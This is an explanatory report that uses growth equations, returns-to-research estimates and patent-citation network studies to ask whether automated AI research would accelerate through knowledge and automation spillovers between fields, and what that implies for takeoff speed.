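# Whether automated AI research would speed up through spillovers between fields

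## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Automated AI research is AI research that AI systems do themselves. They propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result, while people supervise more or less closely. If such systems come to do most research, progress could become much faster in AI, and also in fields such as chemistry or medicine. The speedup could have more than one source, and forecasts differ a good deal depending on the source.

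Suppose an AI company sets a hundred thousand AI agents to work on training methods, and they find an algorithm that achieves the same performance with half the computing power. The algorithm makes the next generation of agents cheaper to run, and those agents find the next improvement sooner. This is a within-field speedup, which means faster progress in a field because of more or better research in that field. Now suppose that optics researchers find a better way to focus the light that prints circuits onto silicon. Chip makers print smaller transistors, AI companies get more computing power for their money, and the better AI that results helps optics researchers design the next lens. This speedup passes through several fields before returning to optics.

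Both explanations could fit the same curve of AI progress. The question is how much each would contribute to a speedup under automated research, and whether each round of spillovers between fields could make the next one faster.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share of Anthropic's approved code that came from AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI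 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

These figures measure work, but a forecaster wants to know about progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated doubling is uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

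Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) did not explain the acceleration. Better chips are the most obvious way for other fields to help AI, so help from other fields is unlikely to have caused it. The speedup observed so far seems to come mostly from AI research helping AI research.

### How research turns into progress

An ideas production function relates a field's inputs to the rate at which it produces new ideas. In a simple version for AI, algorithms improve faster with more researchers, human or artificial, and more computing power for experiments, but more slowly once researchers have found the easy improvements.

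Speeding up one input to AI research does not speed up overall progress by the same factor, though the two are often confused. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference for Anthropic. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms. For capabilities to advance twice as fast without any extra acceleration in compute, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour is increased, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas that the faster pace has already used up, Cotra estimates, with much uncertainty, that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times the labour.

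Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still infers that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Cotra allows for ideas being used up, which is a case of diminishing returns to research, where each advance in a field tends to need more research than the last. A team of ten might halve the cost of training a model in a year, and the next halving might take a team of twenty. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

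Whether a feedback loop can keep accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the long-run percentage growth of a technology for each percent of growth in research effort. If r = 0.5, each doubling of the technology means that four times the research effort is needed to keep the same pace. When the technology is AI software, doubling its efficiency means the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. That is only half the effort required, so progress slows down. If r = 1.5, each doubling requires only about 1.6 times the effort, while the number of researchers still doubles, so progress speeds up. The dividing line is r = 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and stress that the data are limited.

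All this treats AI research as isolated from other fields. The main reason to think spillovers might matter is that an advance in another field could give AI researchers new ideas when their own have become harder to find, or make their experiments cheaper.

### What can pass from one field to another

A knowledge spillover is an advance in one field that makes research in another field more productive, as when a better way of polishing mirrors lets chip engineers print finer circuits. Liu and Ma (2023), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, describe the pattern of such flows as an innovation network, in which past innovations in one sector may benefit future innovations in others. In practice an innovation network is a table or graph that shows how much each field builds on each other field, and researchers usually fill it in with shares of citations. The field that supplies the ideas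 is upstream and the field that builds on them is downstream, so optics lies upstream of chip making. A project at the National Bureau of Economic Research mapped the network behind 1.8 million US patents. According to NBER's *Innovation Networks and Economic Growth*, this map, together with the growth of patenting in upstream fields, strongly predicted later innovation. (Prediction leaves open whether the upstream advances caused the later ones.)

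Recombination means combining existing ideas into a new one. Diffusion models, the programs behind many image generators, combine neural networks with mathematics that physicists use to describe how particles spread. This recombination was also a knowledge spillover from physics to AI. Either can happen without the other. An AI researcher who combines two familiar training techniques has recombined ideas without any spillover between fields, and a biologist with a sharper microscope benefits from optics without combining any ideas.

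An automation spillover happens when better AI software or chips speed up research in every field that uses AI as labour, whether or not the fields share ideas. A battery laboratory that replaces its AI agents with ones that work twice as fast can screen more materials, even if none of its chemists reads a computer science paper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth among automated researchers, because they give more AI research labour from the same computing hardware. The paper's model covers only AI research, but a company could equally assign the extra AI workers to battery research.

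Economic feedback occurs when higher output funds more machines and research, which raise output again. For example, a drug company that earns more from a medicine it found with AI can use the money to rent more chips and look for another.

People often use "spillovers" to mean recombination, knowledge spillovers or automation spillovers, and even careful models may group some of these together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let both research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. They then distinguish a technological feedback loop across research sectors from an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. That grouping is reasonable for studying whether growth accelerates, but less helpful for studying whether sharing ideas causes the acceleration. In the optics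 example, knowledge passes between fields when optics improves chip making, but optics gets labour in return when the better chips run more AI agents and some of those agents design lenses.

Imagining each mechanism without the other helps separate their effects. If researchers in different fields stopped reading each other's work while the AI agents available to all of them kept improving, any remaining speedup outside AI would come from automation spillovers or economic feedback. If ideas moved freely between fields but the agents stayed at today's number and quality, automation spillovers would no longer contribute to the speedup.

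Overlooking improvements in AI agents can make spillovers between fields look much larger than they are. Suppose a materials laboratory used to find 10 useful compounds a year and now finds 18. Better agents alone would have raised the number by 50%, to 15, and a method from another field alone would have raised it by 20%, to 12. The two effects multiply, so together they raise it to 18. An observer who noticed the borrowed method but not the new agents would attribute the full 80% increase to shared ideas, instead of 20%. This mistake is easy to make with citation data, because a laboratory normally cites the paper a method came from but may cite nothing for its agents' work.

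Whether spillovers would speed up automated research depends on the kind of spillover. Someone could consistently expect enormous automation spillovers and hardly any change in how much fields learn from each other.

### Why the source of the speedup matters to takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI progress, or the whole economy, accelerates once AI can do most research. A fast takeoff might compress years of advances into months, while a slow one would leave companies and governments some time to see what was happening and respond.

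Every feedback loop has a delay. When AI improves AI software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) puts at about three months. When AI improves chip design, manufacturers have to add the new technology to their factories and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. Building new chip factories takes years. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a model of feedback within AI research, the length of the development cycle also limits how fast a loop can amplify itself once research is moving quickly.

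Some invented numbers give a feel for how much this matters. Let a software loop take three months, and let each turn make research 20% faster. After two years the loop has turned eight times and research runs about 4.3 times as fast. A loop through a new factory, with a delay of two years, has turned once. Even if that single turn made research 50% faster, the software loop would be far ahead. (The sum ignores diminishing returns, and AI might shorten the delays.)

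A slow loop can still be the stronger one over a longer period. Forethought roughly estimated the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50% for the software loop alone and about 75% for software and chip technology together. So someone who expects software progress to fade on its own can still expect a later acceleration. Loops through other fields can also be fast. A new theorem could help AI researchers within days because mathematicians need no factory, whereas a new chemical process has to go through laboratories and plants. The delay depends on which fields the loop runs through, so a forecaster needs to know where the spillovers come from as well as how large they are.

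### Two questions in one

Would progress in other fields speed up AI research, and would AI speed up progress in other fields? People tend to ask both questions at once, but the answers can differ.

AI could speed up other fields without those fields speeding up AI, and the reverse is also possible. AI agents might double the pace of work in botany while botanists discovered nothing useful to AI research, in which case AI would advance only as fast as its own research allowed. Optics and materials science might keep giving AI companies better chips while AI did little for optics, because the experiments took as long as before. A self-reinforcing loop needs spillovers in both directions, each strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns along the way.

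There are reasons to doubt both that AI would speed up other fields and that other fields would speed up AI. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, while advances in a field like biology might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. They acknowledge that even AI systems far better than people might not greatly accelerate technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. There is less modelling of how other fields might speed up AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an extension to several research sectors (software, hardware and data) as future work.

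There is also one good reason not to dismiss the idea. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows, in a model with several organisations, that improvements they can share can make research as a whole self-amplifying even when no organisation's research would be self-amplifying on its own. The model is about organisations, but something similar could hold for fields. If so, estimating each field's progress in isolation and adding up the results would miss the acceleration.

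The work begins with a growth equation that separates the progress a field generates itself from the progress other fields cause. The next step is to map the flows between fields with patent citations and test whether those flows are causal and have compounded. The estimates then go into a growth model with automated researchers. The remaining steps are to examine evidence on whether AI helps people connect distant ideas, and then to forecast takeoff speed.

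## Separating growth from within a field and growth from other fields

Optics and chip making can each speed up because more people work in the field, or because the other field has learned something useful. A growth equation can separate these causes by giving each its own exponent. The usual starting point is an equation for a single field, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Researchers have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*. Adding a second field, j, gives this equation for field i:

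dAᵢ/dt = θᵢ × Rᵢ^λ × Aᵢ^(1−β) × Aⱼ^φ

With more than two fields, each extra field adds another factor like the last one.

A is a field's stock of knowledge. Researchers measure it indirectly, for example by how much computation a dollar's worth of chips can do. The left side is the amount of knowledge the field gains per year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that covers everything else that affects how productive the field's research is.

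The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

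β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the field advances. Existing knowledge helps researchers, but they have also used up the easy ideas, and the exponent 1 − β combines both effects. If β = 1, then each time the field's knowledge doubles, the same effort produces half the percentage growth. If β = 0, research never gets harder.

The last exponent, φ (phi), is the spillover elasticity, which is the percentage change in one field's rate of progress when another field's knowledge rises by one percent. If φ = 0.3, a 10% increase in optics knowledge immediately makes progress in chip making about 3% faster.

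Papers use these letters differently, which can cause misreadings. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), φ is the exponent on AI software's own knowledge, written as 1 − β in the equation above. One of the paper's conditions for an explosion is φ + λ > 1, which translates to λ > β and does not involve help from other fields.

### Growth in the long run

Dividing the equation by Aᵢ gives the field's growth rate, g. For that rate to stay constant, the things that raise it and the things that lower it have to cancel out. Growing research effort raises it by λ times the growth of effort, n. Advances in the other field raise it by φ times that field's growth. Diminishing returns lower it by β times the field's own growth. Setting the sum to zero gives λnᵢ + φgⱼ − βgᵢ = 0, and dividing by β gives:

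gᵢ = r × nᵢ + s × gⱼ, where r = λ/β and s = φ/β

The first term is growth from the field's own research effort, and the second is growth that comes through the other field. If there are several other fields, each has its own term like the second.

As before, r is the returns to research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes it as the number of times output doubles when the total research input so far doubles.

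s is the long-run counterpart of φ. The two can differ a lot, because a field that receives a useful idea moves ahead and then finds its next advances harder. Suppose φ = 0.3. In a field where research gets harder slowly, with β = 0.5, s is 0.6. If β = 2, s is only 0.15. So an estimate of how much an outside advance helps at first does not show how much it matters in the long run, unless there is also an estimate of β for the field that receives it.

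### An example with two fields

Suppose optics and chip making are identical, with r = 1, and research effort in each grows by 2% a year. Without spillovers, each field grows by 2% a year. If s = 0.3, each grows by 2% plus 0.3 times the other's growth. Both grow at the same rate, g, so g = 2% + 0.3g, which gives g = 2%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.86% a year.

The extra growth builds up in rounds. The first 2% in each field adds 0.6% to the other, which adds 0.18%, then 0.054%, and so on, for a total of 0.86% extra growth in each field.

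| s | Growth of each field per year | Share that comes through the other field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | none |
| 0.3 | 2.86% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 90% |

In this example, the share of growth that comes through the other field equals s. Predicting that progress will come "mainly through spillovers" therefore means predicting that s is above 0.5. But growth explodes only if s is above 1, and it is steady in every row of the table, even when spillovers supply 90% of it. So heavy dependence between fields is not evidence that their growth will explode.

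The 30% figure measures how much chip making relies on knowledge from optics, including some that started as research in chip making, went to optics and came back. If optics stopped adding researchers, chip making would still grow by about 2.2% a year instead of 2.86%, so growing research effort in optics accounts for 0.66 percentage points, or 23% of the growth.

If research effort in chip making grows by 4% a year instead of 2%, while effort in optics keeps growing at the same rate as before, chip making grows by about 5.1% a year in the long run and optics by 3.5%. If effort grows by 4% in both fields, each grows by 5.7%. Chip making therefore gets about three quarters of the possible speedup from its own extra effort, and optics gets a little under a quarter without any extra effort. With spillovers of this size, a field loses fairly little of the possible speedup if its research is automated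 and research in neighbouring fields is not.

### When spillovers make growth explode

Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising so fast that the model reaches infinity at a finite date. To see when spillovers cause this, suppose optics gains an extra 10% of knowledge. If s = 0.3 in both directions, chip making eventually gains about 3% and optics gets back about 0.9%, so the gain fades. If s = 1.2, chip making gains about 12% and optics gets back about 14%, which is more than the original 10%, so the next round is larger.

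With two fields, all that matters is whether a round trip returns more than it began with. The gain from a round trip is one field's s multiplied by the other's, so growth explodes when that product is above 1. Put in terms of the original exponents, the product of the two spillover exponents has to be greater than the product of the two beta terms:

φ₁₂ × φ₂₁ > β₁ × β₂

Here φ₁₂ is the effect of field 2's knowledge on field 1, φ₂₁ is the reverse, and both betas are positive. If either φ is zero, the product is zero.

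With more fields, a gain can return by many routes, so it is easier to put every value of s in a table. Each row is a field that receives knowledge, each column is a field that supplies it, and the diagonal is zero because r already covers a field's effect on itself. Multiplying a list of gains by the table gives the next round of gains. After many rounds, the gains grow or shrink by a steady factor per round, which is the table's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. If this factor is below one, the rounds add up to a finite total and growth settles down, but if it is above one, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. Liu and Ma add up rounds of spillovers in the same way to work out how a country should divide its researchers between fields. They give later rounds less weight because their benefits arrive later.

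Checking fields two at a time can miss explosive growth, because weak links between many fields can cause it even when a fairly strong link between two would not. Suppose there are five fields and s = 0.3 between every pair. For any two of them, the product is 0.09, well below 1. But each field receives spillovers from four others, so the spectral radius is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and growth explodes.

The table also has to contain estimates of s, not just shares. In Liu and Ma's main model, the exponents on all fields' knowledge, including a field's own, add up to one. They assume this to get sustained growth without an explosion. Any table whose rows each add up to one, including a table of citation shares, has a spectral radius of exactly one. Citation shares show where a field's borrowed ideas come from, but how much those ideas speed up research has to be estimated separately.

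Growth can accelerate slowly even when the spectral radius is above one. In the two-field example with β = 1, if s is changed to 1.2 and growth starts at 3% a year, it would take about 24 years to reach 6%, and the model would reach infinity after about 73 years. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore needs the starting growth rate and the size of the exponents as well as the test result.

There is also good reason to doubt that spillovers alone have ever been this strong. A single field could explode with a fixed number of human researchers only if β were negative, so that research got easier as the field advanced. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds this fairly implausible for AI software. Two fields with s above 1 would also explode with a fixed number of human researchers, so a similar doubt applies to them.

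Automation changes the test because research effort then grows with the technology instead of at a fixed 2%. This is why r = 1 was the dividing line for automated AI research, while a field in the equations here can have r above 1 and still grow steadily. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition for several fields with automated research, and their condition also includes economic feedback.

### Shared inputs are not shared ideas

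Two fields can speed up together without any spillovers between them. Suppose botanists and bridge engineers never read each other's work, but both use computers, and cheaper computing adds 1% a year to what their research effort can achieve. The number of researchers in each field grows by 2% a year and r = 1, so both fields grow by 3% a year. Someone who counted only researchers, and attributed the remaining percentage point of growth to spillovers between botany and engineering, would estimate s = 1/3, although the true value is zero.

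Erdil and colleagues warn about this problem, citing as an example a study of software progress that counts researchers but leaves out the growing computing power used in experiments. The solution is either to include computing power in research effort or to give it its own row and column in the table.

The model in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008) shows how to separate the two kinds of growth. In the model, research uses capital goods as well as people, and when capital goods get cheaper, research gets the same boost in every industry. The equation includes this boost in a term separate from knowledge spillovers. With the paper's values for the United States, cheaper capital accounts for slightly more than half of that term, and population growth for the rest.

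### Faster growth can be temporary

Doubling the growth rate of research effort raises a field's growth rate for as long as effort keeps growing faster. A one-time increase in effort doesn't raise it permanently, but the effects of the two changes can look alike for a long time.

In the earlier example of two fields with s = 0.3 and λ = β = 1, suppose a new research tool gives every researcher in both fields a one-time 50% increase in productivity. Growth immediately jumps from 2.86% to 4.29% a year, then falls to about 3.9% after ten years and 3.4% after 35 years, and eventually returns to 2.86%. Both fields end up with about 78% more knowledge than they would have had without the tool, but growth never accelerates after the initial jump.

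Economists have disagreed about whether such effects last. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) points out that in early models of research and growth, a larger research sector permanently raised the growth rate. That paper and the equation used here belong to the later "semi-endogenous" school, in which the growth of the inputs determines long-run growth. Most other changes affect only the level of technology and the path towards it.

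The chess program Stockfish is a real example of a jump. Erdil and colleagues tracked how much computing power it needed to play at the same level from 2013 to 2024. Improvement was mostly gradual, with a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced methods based on neural networks. Someone who drew a trend line from only 2019 to 2021 would conclude that progress in computer chess had permanently become much faster.

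METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is ambiguous in the same way. The doubling could be the first step of an acceleration or the effect of one very good set of tools. Evidence of an acceleration would be several measurements showing that the growth rate keeps rising, and by more than the growth of inputs can explain.

### Where one field ends and another begins

Whether the jump in Stockfish was a spillover depends only on how the field is defined. It was a spillover if the field is computer chess, because neural networks came from outside, but it was progress within the field if the field is AI software.

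In the two-field example, merging optics and chip making into one field, "chip technology", changes how much growth counts as spillovers but not how much growth there is. The help each half gave the other (φ = 0.3) becomes part of the merged field's effect on itself, so β falls from 1 to 0.7 and the returns to research rise from 1 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The merged field still grows by 2.86% a year, but the share of growth from spillovers falls from 30% to zero. Merging also doesn't change whether growth explodes, because the merged β becomes negative exactly when s is above 1.

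An estimate of r may therefore already include spillovers. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of a field's technology by the growth of its research effort. In the example, doing this for chip making alone gives 1.43, although the true value is 1. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI that Chan and colleagues cite come from historical data. If ideas from other fields had supplied 30% of the progress in those data and the estimates had not allowed for it, the returns to AI's own research would be between 0.84 and 1.33. The lower figure is below the threshold for a self-sustaining software loop. Adding a separate term for spillovers while keeping the original estimates would count the same progress twice.

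Broad categories can also hide spillovers. Ngai and Samaniego included spillovers between industries in their theory, but left them out of their calculations because, in each of the 14 durable-goods industries they examined, most patent citations went to patents from the same industry. They used the finest division their data sources allowed, but the industries were still broad. Computers and office equipment were a single industry, for example, so nothing that passed between them could count as a spillover.

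Leaving spillovers out affected the other estimates. Productivity in computers and office equipment grew by about 20% a year, and the model had to attribute all of this to the industry's own research and knowledge. That gave an exponent of 0.96 on its own knowledge, or β = 0.04. If half of the growth had come through other industries, the exponent would have been about 0.92. This looks like a small change, but it doubles β, which means research would have been getting harder twice as fast as the model implied. Liu and Ma, who divide technology into 131 classes, find that innovation in one class does respond to earlier innovation in the classes upstream of it. (Their data and methods differ too, so the finer division may not be the only reason.)

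For some technologies, no boundary around the relevant research works well. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of how much research various technologies need. They gave up because the price depended on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research, according to a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote.

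Boundaries that are too narrow also cause problems. If training methods, data selection and chip programming are all separate fields, almost every advance in AI counts as a spillover. The choice of boundary affects the measured growth of research effort too. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could explain progress in chess programs by the number of people working on the leading programs, or by the number of researchers working on game-playing programs anywhere. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller number. If chess programs improved by 20% a year while the narrow count grew by 20% and the broad count by 10%, the estimate of r would be 1 with the narrow count and 2 with the broad count.

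A forecaster should choose the field boundaries before looking at the flows between fields, then repeat the calculation with broader and narrower boundaries. If spillovers supply most of the growth under one reasonable set of boundaries and almost none under another, the forecaster should report both results. For takeoff speed, it also makes sense to keep AI software and chip making separate, even though they depend heavily on each other, because their delays are very different and a merged field would have only one growth rate.

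## Mapping knowledge flows between fields with patent citations

After choosing the boundaries between fields, a forecaster has to measure how much each field builds on the others. The most common data source is patents, whose records go back decades. Each patent describes an invention and cites earlier patents that it builds on or resembles, and the patent office assigns it to a technology class. Counting the citations between classes gives a rough map of which fields build on which.

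Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) drew the best-known map of this kind in *Innovation Network*, the study of 1.8 million US patents behind the National Bureau of Economic Research project mentioned earlier. It covers patents applied for between 1975 and 2004 with at least one inventor living in an American metropolitan area.

### How to build the table

The first step is to choose a classification of patents into fields. Acemoglu and colleagues used one with 484 classes, grouped into 36 subcategories and 6 broad categories. Computer peripherals and computer communications, for example, are separate subcategories of the same category. Finer classes make more of the flows visible, but each class contains fewer patents, so the counts are noisier.

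The next step is to count the citations from each class to every class. If a chip patent cites an optics patent, knowledge has passed from optics to chip making, so learning runs in the opposite direction to the citation. It is easy to mix these up and get the upstream and downstream fields the wrong way round. In these invented counts, each row is a field that cites and each column is a field that receives the citations:

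| | Optics | Chip making | AI software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics | 600 | 160 | 40 | 800 |
| Chip making | 200 | 700 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI software | 10 | 90 | 400 | 500 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row turns the counts into shares. Of the citations in AI software patents, 80% go to other AI software patents, 18% to chip making and 2% to optics. Without this division, the fields with the most patents would dominate the table. A few patents with very long reference lists can also distort a row, so Acemoglu and colleagues gave every citing patent the same total weight.

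The researcher then decides whether to keep citations between patents in the same class. Without them, the row for AI software becomes 90% chip making and 10% optics. Someone who saw only this version might conclude that AI gets 90% of its ideas from chip making, when the true share in the example is 18%.

Leaving out citations within a field still makes sense. A field that grew quickly in the past often keeps growing quickly because of government funding or a booming market, which makes it hard to tell how much its own earlier ideas helped. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore reported most results twice, once for the external network, which excludes citations within a field, and once for the complete network, which includes them. For the growth equation, the external network is the right starting point because β already covers a field's effect on itself. The complete network shows how much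 of a field's learning could have come from outside.

The last step accounts for the age of the cited patent, since some fields pick up ideas from a neighbour within a year and others take much longer. For each pair of fields, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how many citations an average upstream patent received from the downstream field in each of its first ten years. Suppose an average chip patent receives 0.02 citations from AI software patents after one year and 0.05 after two. If chip makers applied for 1,000 patents last year and 800 the year before, their contribution to expected AI patenting this year is 20 + 40 = 60. Adding the contributions from other upstream fields, and from patents up to ten years old, gives the predicted patenting in AI software.

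These lags help forecast takeoff speed by giving a rough idea of how long a loop through another field would take, but they can change. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* compared papers from 2013 to 2022 and found that the average age of cited work rose in sciences outside computer science but stayed about the same in computer science outside AI.

### Predicting patents from upstream patents

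Acemoglu and colleagues built their network from citations made from 1975 to 1994, then used it to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 to 2004. In one of their examples, the subcategories chemical coatings and "nuclear and X-rays" had similar rates of patenting from 1975 to 1984. The nuclear field drew about a quarter of its outside ideas from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings depended to a similar extent on miscellaneous chemicals. From 1985 to 1994, patenting grew much more in miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as much as in the nuclear field.

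Across all 36 subcategories, predicted patenting explained 55% of the variation in actual patenting. Some of that fit arises because large fields tend to stay large and to have large neighbours. A better test removes each field's long-run average and the ups and downs that all fields share, then checks whether a field does unusually well when its upstream fields have been doing unusually well. In this test, predicted patenting explained 14% of the variation within fields. When it was 10% higher, actual patenting was about 8.5% higher, with a margin of error of roughly 5% to 12%.

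The link was weaker for 353 detailed classes, where a 10% rise in predicted patenting went with 3% to 4% more actual patenting. Small classes have noisier counts, which would push the estimate towards zero, so the true effect may not be smaller. But another result suggests that wider trends explain part of the link. When Acemoglu and colleagues totalled each class's patents over the decade and allowed for its earlier patenting, a 10% rise in predicted patenting went with about 3.5% more actual patenting. This fell to about 2% when they compared only classes within the same subcategory.

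A boom across a whole area of technology, or demand from the fields that use an invention, could also make neighbouring fields grow together. In either case, patenting in downstream fields should predict a field's growth about as well as patenting in upstream fields does. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this and found that most of the predictive power came from upstream fields. This makes a simple regional or industry boom less likely to be the full explanation. Showing that upstream advances cause downstream ones requires the stronger tests described in the next section.

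These numbers can't be used as estimates of s in the growth model, because both are correlations between numbers of patents, and a field can produce more patents without its technology improving any faster. The result would also depend heavily on the classification. A table of citation shares has a spectral radius of one, so multiplying it by 0.85 gives a spectral radius of 0.85, which is not far below the threshold for explosive growth. Using the estimate for detailed classes instead gives 0.3 to 0.4.

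The results hold up when any single subcategory is left out, but they depend on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields. This weakness matters a lot for forecasts about AI. The years from 1995 to 2004 included the rise of the internet, so a good part of the evidence may come from one unusual episode. An optimist about spillovers could fairly reply that this episode is the most relevant one available because AI is also a computing technology, but the forecast would still rest on a single case.

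The structure of the network changes slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the shares in their table had a correlation above 0.9 with the shares ten years later and above 0.8 with the shares twenty years later. A forecaster can therefore use an older map without losing much accuracy, at least for periods when people did the research.

### How much stays within a field

Most citations do not travel far. Acemoglu and colleagues measured where a patent's citations came from, one year and ten years after the invention:

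| Source of the citation | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Same detailed class | 62% | 51% |
| Another class in the same subcategory | 10% | 12% |
| Another subcategory in the same broad category | 9% | 12% |
| Another broad category | 19% | 25% |

So 81% of citations stay in the same broad category after one year, and 75% after ten. Ideas do spread further as they get older, but slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves describe spillovers within a field as usually the most important channel through which knowledge builds up. (In the terms used earlier, these are part of a within-field speedup.)

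A patent class's 20 most important upstream classes account for 80% of its citations to other classes, but only the top ten are clearly linked to its later patenting. When the patenting predicted from those ten was 10% higher, actual patenting was about 3% higher. For the next ten classes the figure was 0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and for the rest it was slightly negative.

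Dividing the upstream classes by official category instead gives a similar result. Growth in the same subcategory or broad category predicted a class's later patenting, but growth in other broad categories did not detectably predict it. Still, almost half the citations a class makes to its ten main suppliers go to other broad categories, so a field can have an important supplier that the patent office considers unrelated. A forecaster should identify each field's main suppliers from the citations rather than assume they are the fields with similar names.

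*Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains* (Kim and Magee, 2017) seems at first to contradict all this. It studied 29 technologies, such as batteries, wind turbines and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), using about 500,000 US patents from 1976 to 2013. Only 30% of the citations were to patents in the same technology, while 4% were to patents in one of the other 28 and 66% were to patents outside the set.

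Both results are right for the field boundaries used, and they probably differ mainly because those boundaries differ. Kim and Magee defined each technology narrowly, by what it does and the body of knowledge it uses, and their 29 sets contain only about 11% of the US patents granted in those years. A battery patent that cites a patent on a chemical coating for electrodes would count as citing outside its field, though many people would call the coating battery research.

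Kim and Magee also looked at how the links change over time. Inventors cite more patents than they used to, so a link can appear to strengthen even if the fields are learning no more from each other. To allow for this, Kim and Magee compared the citations between each pair of technologies with the number that random citing would produce. In each period of four or five years, between 2% and 9% of the 406 possible pairs had more citations than expected by chance. Even these links can be small. Computed tomography (CT) scanning and MRI cited each other about 13 times as often as expected by chance, but those citations were only a little over 1% of all the citations the two technologies made.

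About two thirds of the strong links in a given period had also been strong in the period before, and some pairs, such as batteries and fuel cells, stayed strongly linked throughout. The method that best predicted future links relied heavily on existing direct links. Links to the same third field were a poor predictor. In the late 1970s, for example, cameras and LED lighting both had strong links to integrated circuits, but patents in the two fields did not cite each other in the following period. Some strong links did appear abruptly, however, and 20 of the 51 pairs that were strongly linked at some point had no citations between them in the period before the strong link emerged.

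Technologies that already had many connections were also not especially likely to form new ones. The 29 technologies included integrated circuits, whose wide use did not open up flows between many fields, so AI's use in many fields may not do so either.

### What patents miss or distort

Some patent citations don't show that the inventor learned from the earlier invention. Examiners add references to inventions that the inventor may never have heard of, and lawyers add others to protect the claim. Kim and Magee cite a survey of research managers by Adam Jaffe and colleagues, which suggested that patent citations are a noisy but reasonably good sign of what inventors learned from. The US patent office has marked examiners' citations only since 2001, so researchers can drop them and check whether the map changes for later patents, but not for a network from 1975 to 1994.

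Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI. A company that finds a better training method can keep it secret, whereas patenting it would reveal it to competitors. Other AI methods appear in papers or in reports on company websites. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and they suggest that companies are moving to cheaper, faster ways of publishing. Adding citations from papers and preprints recovers some of the missing flows. Public records can't recover secret methods, so the best remedy is to interview researchers or to repeat the forecast with a range of assumptions about how much is missing.

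Patent classes also change over time. Patents on a new technology are at first scattered across old classes, and patent offices later create a class for it and move them there, which can make a knowledge flow seem to appear or vanish. Researchers can address this by applying one version of the classification to every year, then repeating the analysis with a different system. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated theirs with the international classification and got similar results.

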